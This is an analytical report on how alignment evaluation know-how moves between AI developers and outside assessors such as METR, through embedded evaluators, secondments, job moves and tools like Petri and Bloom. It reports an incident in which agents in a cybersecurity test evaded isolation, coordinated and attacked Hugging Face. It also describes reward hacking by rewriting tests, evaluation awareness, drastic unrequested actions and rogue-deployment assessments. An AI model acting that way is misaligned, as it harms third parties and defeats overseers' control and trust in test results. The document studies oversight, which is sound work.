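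2. Each company answered a questionnaire and supplied other confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
3. METR combined this with its own tests and public evidence, and wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before publication. They could comment, but they had no right to approve it.

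METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust.

Companies could redact or anonymise any confidential information about themselves, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without an announcement until it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether another company took part and then left.

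METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. It pushed back on relatively few redactions, and it dropped some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not central to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

Avoiding comparisons probably made it easier to get four rivals to take part, but it also limited what they could learn. A developer has a reason to find out how a competitor catches a certain kind of misbehaviour if it reads that the competitor does so much sooner. If the exercise passed on any know-how, it most likely did so through the private reports, which could have included such advice with the names removed.

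In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR updated answers to parts of the questionnaire for an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a guide for outside assessors on setting up the harness for Codex, its coding agent. A guide like this can prevent, without a visit, the problem Anthropic had in 2025, when its harness may have held OpenAI's models back. But the June terms for publication were stricter than those of the joint exercise, because OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR (2026) wrote.

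METR has also posted researchers inside developers for weeks at a time to test how the companies oversee their own AI agents.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

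OpenAI brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026).

The original plan was a single two-day visit at the end of July. In their first report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put its datasets together, so OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear these up and run more experiments. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, and on 15 and 16 August OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. The three investigators could not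 read all of this, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

The investigators corrected at least one misunderstanding on their return visits. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the agents' messages, and the investigators first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the activity. An OpenAI employee might have told them this, or they might have worked it out from the fuller data, so the example supports repeat visits more strongly than it supports working inside the company.

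OpenAI received a private report with over 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning and drew on the investigation in its own account of the incident. OpenAI could redact any confidential information from METR's public report and allowed it to include only thirty direct quotations from reasoning traces. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The agreed scope left out earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for fixing the problem. Experienced outsiders might have had the most to teach about those plans. The exclusion of training incidents is also notable because, as The Decoder reports, METR had argued in July that a thorough investigation requires investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

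### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's longest published stay at a developer was at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This was about half a year of one person's work, compared with at most 18 person-days at OpenAI.

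The evaluators wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's best estimate was that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

While this work was under way, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The six-person team had company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

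This looks like the visits that taught the Glasgow physicists to measure the Q of sapphire, though it lasted far longer. An important difference is that Checkhov already knew how to get a high Q, while at Anthropic much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Two teams in that position can develop a method together, but neither has a finished skill to teach the other.

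The public learned less than METR's access might suggest. Anthropic could redact any confidential information, while METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is von Hippel's case of know-how that is worth more to a firm when no other firm has it. The subject was unusually sensitive, however, and a developer might be less protective of a better way to test for deception.

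During the same stay, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, using a private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR had been harsher about the February edition. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models, and METR objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions. METR had relevant experience to pass on, because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. If Anthropic's later surveys avoid these faults, that would be some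 evidence that it learned from the review, although the review is public and other developers can learn the same thing from it.

After the joint exercise, METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round of risk assessment from August to October. METR now proposes to divide this work into three subjects: a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be hiding worse ones, whether its agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up its research. The results METR has published from inside companies in those months cover only Anthropic and OpenAI. It has studied these two companies in more depth, but has fewer developers to compare.

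The table sets out how the terms of METR's work have varied.

| Work | Developer | What METR saw besides the model's answers | Developer's control over what METR published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, summer 2025 | OpenAI | Reasoning traces, checklist answers | Review and approval |
| Joint exercise, February–March 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Reasoning traces, questionnaire answers, other internal information | Redaction of its own information |
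| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI | Reasoning traces, updated answers, harness guide | Review and approval |
| Hugging Face incident, July–August 2026 | OpenAI | Transcripts with reasoning, answers from staff | Redaction of confidential information |
| Speed of AI research, August–October 2026 | Anthropic | Internal data, staff interviews | Redaction of confidential information |

### What developers have changed

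A 2025 methodology review is the clearest case of a developer changing its practice on outside advice. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone could download and retrain, OpenAI fine-tuned a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks, to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it. Few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked METR and other assessors to criticise its method.

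Over several weeks, OpenAI sent the outside evaluators results and details of the fine-tuning, and they sent back recommendations. OpenAI then changed its final procedure, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. That October, METR published a summary of its own advice and OpenAI's response.

So people who could not have run the experiment themselves still improved it. They evidently had judgment about experimental design that OpenAI's team lacked or had not applied. OpenAI's account describes an exchange of data and structured comments, which may have needed little personal contact. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's staff now design such experiments better without help.

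The other documented changes are smaller. OpenAI assembled better datasets after METR criticized the first ones, and Anthropic discovered its fourth cybersecurity incident while preparing transcripts for METR. In both cases, an outsider's request led the company to do something it already knew how to do.

### Carrying practice between rivals

These changes all involve one developer and its reviewers. No developer appears to have said publicly that it adopted a practice METR had seen at a competitor. Such a statement would be unlikely even if this had happened, because METR would have to keep the source secret and the developer might never learn where the practice came from.

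Contracts discourage evaluators from carrying know-how between companies. In the excerpts OpenAI has published from its agreements with outside assessors, confidential information includes knowledge of its programming techniques and research. Assessors promise "not to use it in any way, commercially or otherwise", except in their work for OpenAI. Read literally, this would stop an evaluator who picked up a better test for deception at OpenAI from using it at Anthropic the following month. METR's own terms may differ, but it also restricts what its staff can tell each other. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026), so a lesson may never reach the colleague who could make best use of it.

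Such rules work better for facts than for judgment. Someone who has read thousands of reasoning traces from several companies will probably be quicker to notice an odd one at the next, and can't practically set that experience aside. If evaluators do carry tacit knowledge between rivals, this is probably how, and it would be almost impossible to document.

METR's questions have spread more visibly. OpenAI answered the checklist in 2025, and within a year Anthropic, Google and Meta were answering a questionnaire with a similar purpose. All four companies now have some practice explaining to an outsider why their test results should be trusted.

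An older idea, the responsible scaling policy, has spread further. METR set out its basic parts in September 2023. Under such a policy, a developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. METR says many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea, and its *Updates* page lists eight companies with published safety policies by February 2025, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But because METR had published the idea, most of those companies could have adopted it without letting an evaluator work inside them. A policy also records what a company has decided to do, which is easier to copy than the skill of doing it well.

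### Auditors by the end of December

Many more outsiders may soon be working inside developers. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and to announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then to review compliance.

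The commitments are voluntary, and none sets a deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies are due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards must be in place, so the first auditors may have little to check against.

Besides METR, the evaluators Anthropic has already named include SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and safeguards and carry out alignment assessments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. There are probably too few experienced alignment evaluators to absorb that much money, so many of the people it pays for will presumably have to learn the work inside Anthropic. At first, more know-how may therefore flow from Anthropic to its evaluators than the other way. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of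 Hugging Face told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

A draft bill in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Resident evaluators from one government body could compare how several developers work, as METR did, without needing an invitation. The confidentiality rules Congress attached would determine whether they could pass on what they saw.

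### May an auditor teach?

Anthropic's description of embedded evaluators covers assessing how the company operates, verifying that it keeps its safety commitments, identifying blind spots and reporting incidents. It does not mention coaching staff or designing fixes. Evaluators usually have to explain a blind spot in order to report it, and the explanation teaches something. Helping to build a fix is riskier, because evaluators may later have to judge their own work, which weakens their independence.

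The gpt-oss review suggests a workable compromise. Outside assessors made recommendations, and OpenAI chose among them and recorded its reasons, so the assessors could teach without becoming responsible for the result. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was much closer to pure checking, because the planned fixes were out of scope. The accord's published deadlines do not establish which approach the new auditors should follow.

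Cotra (2026) doubts that auditing in the ordinary sense is possible yet. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control. Cotra made this argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity a month after the OpenAI investigation.

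If that is right, the first auditors will have to work out with each company what counts as good evidence, and both sides should learn a good deal from it. But Cotra also argues against relying on opaque judgment, because nobody can develop safety standards from it, and this is a serious objection to leaving the skill tacit. An evaluator may rightly distrust a reassuring score without being able to say exactly why. Colleagues can learn by working beside that evaluator, but the public has to take the verdict on trust.

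## Secondments and job moves between organisations

Someone on secondment joins the host's team and does a share of its work before returning to their own employer, whereas an embedded evaluator works beside a developer's staff to assess them. If people learn judgment about alignment mainly from experienced colleagues, secondments should be one of the best ways to acquire it. But AI companies have hardly tried them, and know-how in this field spreads mostly when people change jobs.

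### What happens to a skill on a secondment

Suppose developer A is poor at catching deception in its tests, developer B is good at it, and A sends a researcher to B for six months.

The secondee needs enough prior knowledge to recognise what B does well, and enough standing at A for colleagues to listen afterwards. A will be tempted to send someone it can spare, but that person may lack the knowledge or the standing.

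At B, the researcher learns by doing B's work. That might mean reading transcripts from a model B is about to release, saying which ones look deceptive, and hearing why colleagues disagree. The researcher gains most of the skill at this stage, and B may also learn from the researcher's questions. But a host worried about its secrets may give the researcher a side project, which teaches much less. Colleagues also have to be willing to explain their reasoning. *Inpatriates as Agents of Cross Unit Knowledge Flows* (2010), a study of staff posted from a multinational's subsidiary to its headquarters, warns that such postings do not pass on knowledge automatically. The newcomer is often in a minority, which makes it harder to gain influence or build a network.

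The skill is most likely to be lost after the researcher returns to A. A has different models and tools, so some of what the researcher learned no longer applies. The rest is useful only if A provides a suitable task and lets the researcher change how the team works. Colleagues can then learn the skill by working beside the researcher. If the researcher goes back to an old job that doesn't use the skill, or leaves A soon afterwards, A gains almost nothing from the six-month secondment.

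Secondments also create contacts between the two organisations, and this benefit doesn't depend on any of the above. *The Bridging Role of Expatriates and Inpatriates in Knowledge Transfer* describes how posted staff link people in the two places. After the secondment, somebody at A knows whom to phone at B, as the laser builders and steel engineers did.

### Secondments in AI

No developer appears to have publicly documented a secondment of alignment staff to a rival, but similar arrangements have been proposed. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) discusses a joint international project on AI safety and suggests offering developers' safety researchers dual appointments in it. The aim was to keep them at the companies that build frontier models, because safety researchers may need to be close to frontier model development to understand it.

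There is slightly more evidence of secondments to government. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as UK AISI was then called, advertised a technical post open to people on loan or secondment for 12 to 24 months. A second advert, covering partly different grades, offered the same terms. Neither advert shows that anyone came from a developer, and in the British civil service a loan usually means a move from another department.

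The British government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain no term on secondments. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), from DSIT, the department that oversees UK AISI, provides for continued research with the institute. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) mentions a possible programme for sharing technical information with the institute. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) comes closest to lending people, since under it the company may provide engineering expertise to government departments, but this is for improving public services. All three documents are voluntary and not legally binding, and none prevents secondments.

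A separate research agreement with Google DeepMind is more promising for alignment. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and "dedicated work between our teams". One of the first subjects is how to monitor models' reasoning for signs of misalignment. The most useful part of a secondment is working on a real problem together, and a joint project can provide that without anyone changing employer, even temporarily.

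Developers have also promised expert help to a new British body, the AI Biosecurity Lab. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), Anthropic will contribute dedicated technical support, and Google DeepMind's scientists will collaborate on research. The announcement does not mention secondments, but it suggests that developers will make specialists available to a government body, at least on a subject where they have few secrets to protect from each other.

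Organisations seldom announce short secondments, so a few may have happened unnoticed. But a regular exchange of alignment staff between major developers would be hard to keep secret. The best evidence on how secondments work comes from older industries.

### SEMATECH: engineers from fourteen rivals

In 1987, after losing much of the world market to Japan, fourteen American computer chip makers set up a joint research organisation called SEMATECH. The members included direct competitors such as Intel and Advanced Micro Devices. They provided at least half of its budget of about $200 million a year, and the US Department of Defense contributed $100 million. SEMATECH was meant to develop better manufacturing methods and get them into the members' factories quickly.

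SEMATECH relied on staff borrowed from its member companies, whom it called assignees. GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), an audit for Congress, found that assignees held 181, or 51%, of the engineering and management posts in the operating divisions. By March 1991 they held 212 of 336 such posts, about 63%. A posting typically lasted two years, and SEMATECH reimbursed the companies for the assignees' salaries. It usually gave legal and finance jobs to permanent staff because those jobs had little to do with passing on technology.

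The selection rules dealt with several of the risks described above. SEMATECH asked for people with five to ten years of directly related experience who were among the top 10 to 15% in their field. One company screened seven applicants for each one it sent for interview. It also wanted people who had been with the company for around five years, long enough to have contacts who would listen to them later. SEMATECH promised not to hire an assignee permanently without the member's agreement, because companies that feared losing their best people would not send them.

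The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) noted that members could consult their assignees in Austin, Texas, about areas of special concern. This meant they did not have to wait two years for results. A developer could hardly expect to consult a researcher on secondment to a rival in this way.

The first departures were not very encouraging. Of the 41 assignees who had left by June 1989, only 12 had completed their term and gone back to their company. Eight had retired or resigned from the company that sent them, and three had not fitted in at SEMATECH. The rest included eight people on temporary assignments and nine from the start-up team in California who had never intended to move to Texas. GAO warned that it was too early to judge the scheme.

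Later evidence was better. For GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991), auditors interviewed technical executives from seven member companies. Five said personal contact through the assignees was the most effective way to transfer technology, one preferred workshops and seminars, and one preferred written reports. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) covers interviews with 19 of the 79 assignees who had returned to their companies over about a year. Fourteen called the posting valuable or very valuable, and almost all said they would do it again.

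These are opinions, mostly from people with a stake in the scheme, and GAO chose the seven executives partly because they were available. Nobody tested whether the returned engineers' colleagues could do anything new. The National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003) found only three studies of SEMATECH with any claim to rigour. One calculated what members gained from a sample of projects, a figure that would include both the value of the research and any skill that assignees brought back.

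SEMATECH also had some success with documents. In November 1988 it gave each member a package of blueprints, specifications and manuals for its new clean room, the dust-free area where chips are made. It also held a three-day workshop for over 200 people and later sent written answers to their 194 questions. Six members planned to copy the technology, and by 1991 two of the seven executives said their companies had used it to build new plants. Although these companies already knew how to build clean rooms, and a three-day workshop offers much more than a manual, the transfer did not require anyone to take a two-year posting.

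One of the consortium's most useful discoveries was that some of its members' secrecy had achieved little. GAO reports that in many cases members found they had been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems. AI developers may well be in the same position. Several have probably fixed the same faults in their auto-graders without knowing that the others had too.

### NUMMI: the managers who came home

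General Motors (GM) closed its assembly plant in Fremont, California, in 1982. Two years later it reopened the plant with Toyota as a joint venture called NUMMI, which ran on Toyota's production system. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cultural Transformation at NUMMI*, the plant went from one of GM's worst to a world-class operation. GM posted managers there, where they could watch the system working every day.

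GM's other plants were slow to benefit. According to a summary of Inkpen's *Knowledge Transfer and International Joint Ventures* (2008), the company first tried to copy single tools into them, such as the andon cord, which a worker pulls to signal a problem on the line. These attempts failed because the other plants lacked the team structure that the tools depended on, including people whose job was to help when someone pulled the cord.

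The managers who returned did not fill the gap. The first group became isolated "itinerants" who had no shared language for explaining to colleagues what they had seen. Inkpen had earlier listed this difficulty among the usual obstacles to learning from a partner, along with "not invented here", the tendency to dismiss outside ideas. So the skill was lost mainly at the last two steps, return and application, and a better posting could not have prevented that.

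GM did learn from Toyota in the end. In *Learning through alliances*, Inkpen (2005) observes that firms more often than not learn little from their partners, but treats GM as an exception. He calls the knowledge that passed from Toyota through NUMMI a key factor in GM's steady gains in quality and productivity relative to its main rivals. His main explanation is that GM began to organise the transfer systematically instead of leaving it to individuals, though he also considers whether success depended on managing change inside GM. The two explanations are difficult to separate with only one company to study.

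An alignment team could easily repeat GM's first mistake. Suppose a secondee returns from a developer where any researcher who distrusts a safety score can hold up a release until someone has read the transcripts. The team could copy that rule in an afternoon, but it will work only if experienced people have time to read the transcripts and managers accept the delay, neither of which the returning researcher can arrange alone.

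### Reviewers from other nuclear plants

The nuclear power industry uses much shorter visits. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including experienced staff from other companies' plants. The team members watch people at work as well as read the procedures, then report confidentially to the plant's managers. Operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster.

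A borrowed reviewer is in effect on a very short secondment. Someone who runs a control room in one state spends a couple of weeks watching another control room, discusses its strengths and weaknesses with the team, and takes those comparisons home. The visited plant gets advice from people who do the same job. METR's evaluators can offer a developer much, but not advice of this kind, because they have not trained a frontier model themselves.

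Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributes much of the organisation's influence to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin all of them. Each operator therefore had a strong reason to want the others to improve.

American reactors became more reliable over the following decades, but it is hard to say how much the visits contributed. Every American operator joined INPO, which leaves no group for comparison, and government regulation became stricter over the same period. The operators were also hardly rivals. In INPO's early years most of them were regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping another plant. In von Hippel's terms, the value of keeping operating know-how exclusive was close to zero, whereas AI developers clearly benefit from keeping much of what they know exclusive.

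Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies hope to launch the body by early 2027. They modelled it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. According to SiliconANGLE, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind separately proposed a standards body and suggested that the private sector supply most of the technical talent.

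Specialists on loan to the new authority from several developers could test models together and then return to their companies, as SEMATECH's engineers and INPO's reviewers did. Permanent hires would take their skills out of those companies. But Li Jia (2026), writing in Chinese for the news site Wallstreetcn, reported that the planners had not yet decided whether the authority would test models itself. If it only writes standards, borrowed staff will have far fewer chances to learn from one another's judgment.

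### Where alignment researchers have moved

Job moves between AI organisations are common, and some have involved many people. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, according to UKTN's *UK government strikes deal with Anthropic to bring AI to public services* (2025). When people who have worked together for years leave as a group, they take both their individual skills and their shared standards for what counts as a good experiment or a worrying result. Collins calls this kind of knowledge collective, and a lone recruit can carry only part of it.

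Government institutes have recruited from developers too. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before becoming the institute's chief technology officer and, in September 2026, its vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute has more than 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with attracting top technical talent despite paying less than the private sector.

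The American institute recruited Paul Christiano. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes him as a pioneer of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to guide a model's training. Li reports that by September 2026 Christiano sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advised CAISI. One person can thus know both a developer and the government body that tests its models, which helps know-how pass between them but also creates conflicts of interest.

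### Did the methods follow them?

Irving's career is the clearest example, because Irving worked on the same method at three organisations. In 2018, at OpenAI, Irving co-wrote the paper that proposed "AI safety via debate", in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can assess answers too difficult to check alone. Irving then moved to Google DeepMind and in 2023 co-wrote a more efficient version. In 2025, at UK AISI, Irving and colleagues published a sketch of how a developer could use debate to argue that a model is safe.

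Jan Leike, who had co-led a large alignment team at OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May 2024 and announced plans to continue the same research there. This included weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. His OpenAI team had published a paper on it five months earlier. Kai Fronsdal's move to UK AISI is more practical evidence that job moves pass on know-how, because Fronsdal had helped build Petri.

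In all three cases the people took a research interest or a tool with them, but it is much less certain that their new colleagues learned anything they could not have got from the published work. For example, Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind together published a founding paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. One co-author, Dario Amodei, went on to help found Anthropic, which trained its early assistants with the method. Having the inventors on staff may have saved Anthropic time and mistakes, but it clearly was not necessary, since developers that employed none of the paper's authors now use the method as well.

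### What patents reveal about learning by hiring

Economists have measured the effect of job moves more precisely in industries that patent their inventions. Inventors have to cite the earlier patents they build on, so if a firm cites a competitor's patents more often after hiring one of its employees, the recruit has probably brought some knowledge along.

Song, Almeida and Wu traced engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones in *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003). The hiring firm was more likely to learn from the former employer when it was less tied to its existing technical approach, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside its core technologies. If the same holds in AI, a government institute or a young company should learn more from a recruit than OpenAI and Anthropic learn by hiring from each other. But Szulanski's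 results suggest that such an organisation may lack the absorptive capacity to benefit.

*Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), by Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal, examines who in a hiring firm uses the knowledge a recruit brings. They compared each recruit's earlier patents with similar patents by people who had not moved. After the move, the hiring firm's use of the recruit's earlier inventions more than tripled on average, rising by about 219%. However, almost half of the increase came from recruits continuing to build on their own ideas, so it overstates how much their new colleagues learned. The recruits' share remained surprisingly high for years.

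This is the best quantitative reason to be careful with the examples from alignment. Debate work may have continued at three organisations because Irving's colleagues learned the method or because Irving kept working on it, although the co-authors at each place must have learned something.

Patents are a poor measure of the skill that matters most here because they don't record habits such as distrusting a reassuring score. An increase in citations shows that a firm has used an idea, but the firm could have read the idea in the patent without acquiring any tacit knowledge. The recruit may only have known which patents were worth reading, though that sort of knowledge is useful in alignment too, where there are far more papers than anyone has time to read.

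### Non-competes and notice periods

Employers can slow these moves with a non-compete clause, which bars an employee from joining a competitor for a set time after leaving. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce such clauses, so a researcher there can resign from one company and start at another almost immediately, but must still protect the former employer's trade secrets. British courts enforce a non-compete if they find it reasonable. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had held some British staff to clauses of up to a year, and paid them during that time not to work for rivals.

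Michigan began to enforce non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that inventors there then changed employer less than inventors in states that still did not enforce them. The effect was stronger for narrow specialists, who have few options outside their own industry. Many alignment researchers are also narrow specialists, but a non-profit or a government institute may not count as a competitor, so a strict non-compete could push some of them towards such organisations.

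After a year's wait under a non-compete, a recruit's detailed knowledge of a former employer's models and harnesses will be largely out of date. Their judgment about how misbehaviour tends to go unnoticed should last longer, though it too needs practice. So a non-compete is better at protecting a company's current secrets than at keeping skills from spreading.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, so that an auditor has less reason to go easy on a future employer. These periods would also slow down one of the few ways in which auditors could learn first-hand how developers train their models.

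### Secondment compared with hiring

A researcher who changes jobs brings years of experience to the new employer and usually has the authority to use it. The former employer loses whatever nobody else there knows, which may be a lot in a small team. In a secondment, the original employer loses only some months of the researcher's work and gets back someone with part of the host's know-how, so both organisations can end up with the skill. But a secondee has much less time to learn than a long-serving employee, and must then persuade colleagues who were not there to adopt what the host does.

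Secondments therefore look better in principle for spreading alignment know-how across the field, since one organisation can improve at alignment without another getting worse. A single developer will usually prefer hiring, though, because it brings in the expert permanently and doesn't need a rival's permission. A secondment also risks turning into a hire, especially when the host can offer more money, which is why SEMATECH promised not to recruit assignees without consent.

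The table compares the conditions that seem to have helped in the three industries with those at AI developers. The last column is a judgment based on what the companies have made public.

| Condition | Where it held | Do AI developers meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The sending company knows enough to use what it learns | SEMATECH | Yes, at the leading developers |
| Each company gains when the others improve | INPO, WANO | Partly, for serious accidents |
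| Companies agree on what they can share | SEMATECH | Seldom, and hardly at all for training |
| Visitors work on real problems | SEMATECH, NUMMI | Not at rivals, as far as is known |
| The sending company can expect its people back | SEMATECH | No known arrangement |
| The company organises the use of what they learned | GM, after a slow start | Unknown |

The developers already have skilled people of their own, which is the hardest condition to create quickly. Most of the conditions they lack depend on agreement between them. SEMATECH's members agreed when they felt threatened by a common competitor, and the nuclear operators agreed after an accident. The attacks by AI agents in summer 2026 have already led Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss common standards, but no published plan includes an exchange of staff.

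Two-year postings would work badly in AI, because the models would change several times before the secondee returned. Shorter, repeated visits, like those the Glasgow physicists learned from, seem more practical. A developer could send someone to work on a host's evaluations for a month, let the home team try the methods on its own models, and then invite a specialist from the host to look at what went wrong.

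A safety institute might be an easier host than a rival, just as SEMATECH gave engineers from competing companies a workplace that no single competitor owned. UK AISI's adverts suggest that it can take people on secondment, and its staff already test models from several developers. A researcher from Anthropic could spend a year there learning how experienced testers read reasoning traces from different companies' models. But OpenAI would have to let the researcher see its models' traces, and it would need a very good reason to agree.

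## Shared tools and written guidance as substitutes for contact

To lend a researcher to a rival, a developer needs the rival's consent and has to trust it with secrets. Publishing a tool or a manual requires neither, and it reaches people the developer would never host. Developers and safety institutes have published many of both since 2025. If people can learn most of the skill from tools and manuals, it matters little that rivals hardly ever exchange staff.

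### How Petri and Bloom run a test

Researchers who test by hand whether a model will blackmail someone have to form a hypothesis, design a scenario, write a fictional company's emails and build its tools, run the model, read the transcripts and add up the results. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates most of these steps, but people still supply the hypothesis and the scenario.

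The user writes a seed instruction, often a single paragraph describing a situation to explore. From this, a model called the auditor writes the system message, plays the user and makes up the output of any tool that the target (the model under test) tries to use. If the target refuses or gets suspicious, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on qualities such as sycophancy. The current version comes with over 170 seeds and 38 scoring scales, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, and running the full set typically takes a few hours.

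Petri is for finding problems, and Bloom is for measuring how common they are. Bloom works in four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). A model reads the user's description of a behaviour and works out how it might appear. It then writes many scenarios meant to elicit the behaviour, runs each one with the target model, and passes the transcripts to a judge. The team produced tests of four behaviours for 16 models in only a few days.

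To check that Bloom measures what it should, its developers gave models hidden instructions to show ten unusual traits and compared them with the same models without those instructions. Bloom told the two apart for nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the transcripts showed was about as common in the ordinary model as in the instructed one.

### Judgment the tools leave to the user

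Someone still has to write good seeds, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how its researchers do this. They list as many ideas as they can, draft seeds for the promising ones, and try these on a few models, sometimes including an older one such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehaves more readily. Then they read the transcripts and rewrite any seed that misled the auditor. Seeds were often too vague, and the auditor filled the gaps with implausible details. A newcomer could follow most of this advice just by reading it. But the researchers also recommend talking ideas through with colleagues as one of the best ways to find scenarios that aren't obvious, which a newcomer working alone can't do.

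Scores also need interpreting. Anthropic's team made the audits more realistic by revising the seeds and adding a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor. Together, these changes cut signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic, unrequested actions, but this may not have meant that they behaved better. When the team read the transcripts, they found that the new scenarios often hid the temptation among mundane material, and some models had missed or ignored it.

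The choice of auditor also makes a large difference. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, or getting credit for a task through a shortcut, such as rewriting a test that the code fails. With the same panel of judges, Grok 4.5 scored 1.7 on average when GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor and 4.8 when another copy of Grok was. Slater and colleagues suggest trying several auditors before the main study, which anyone can do at some extra cost.

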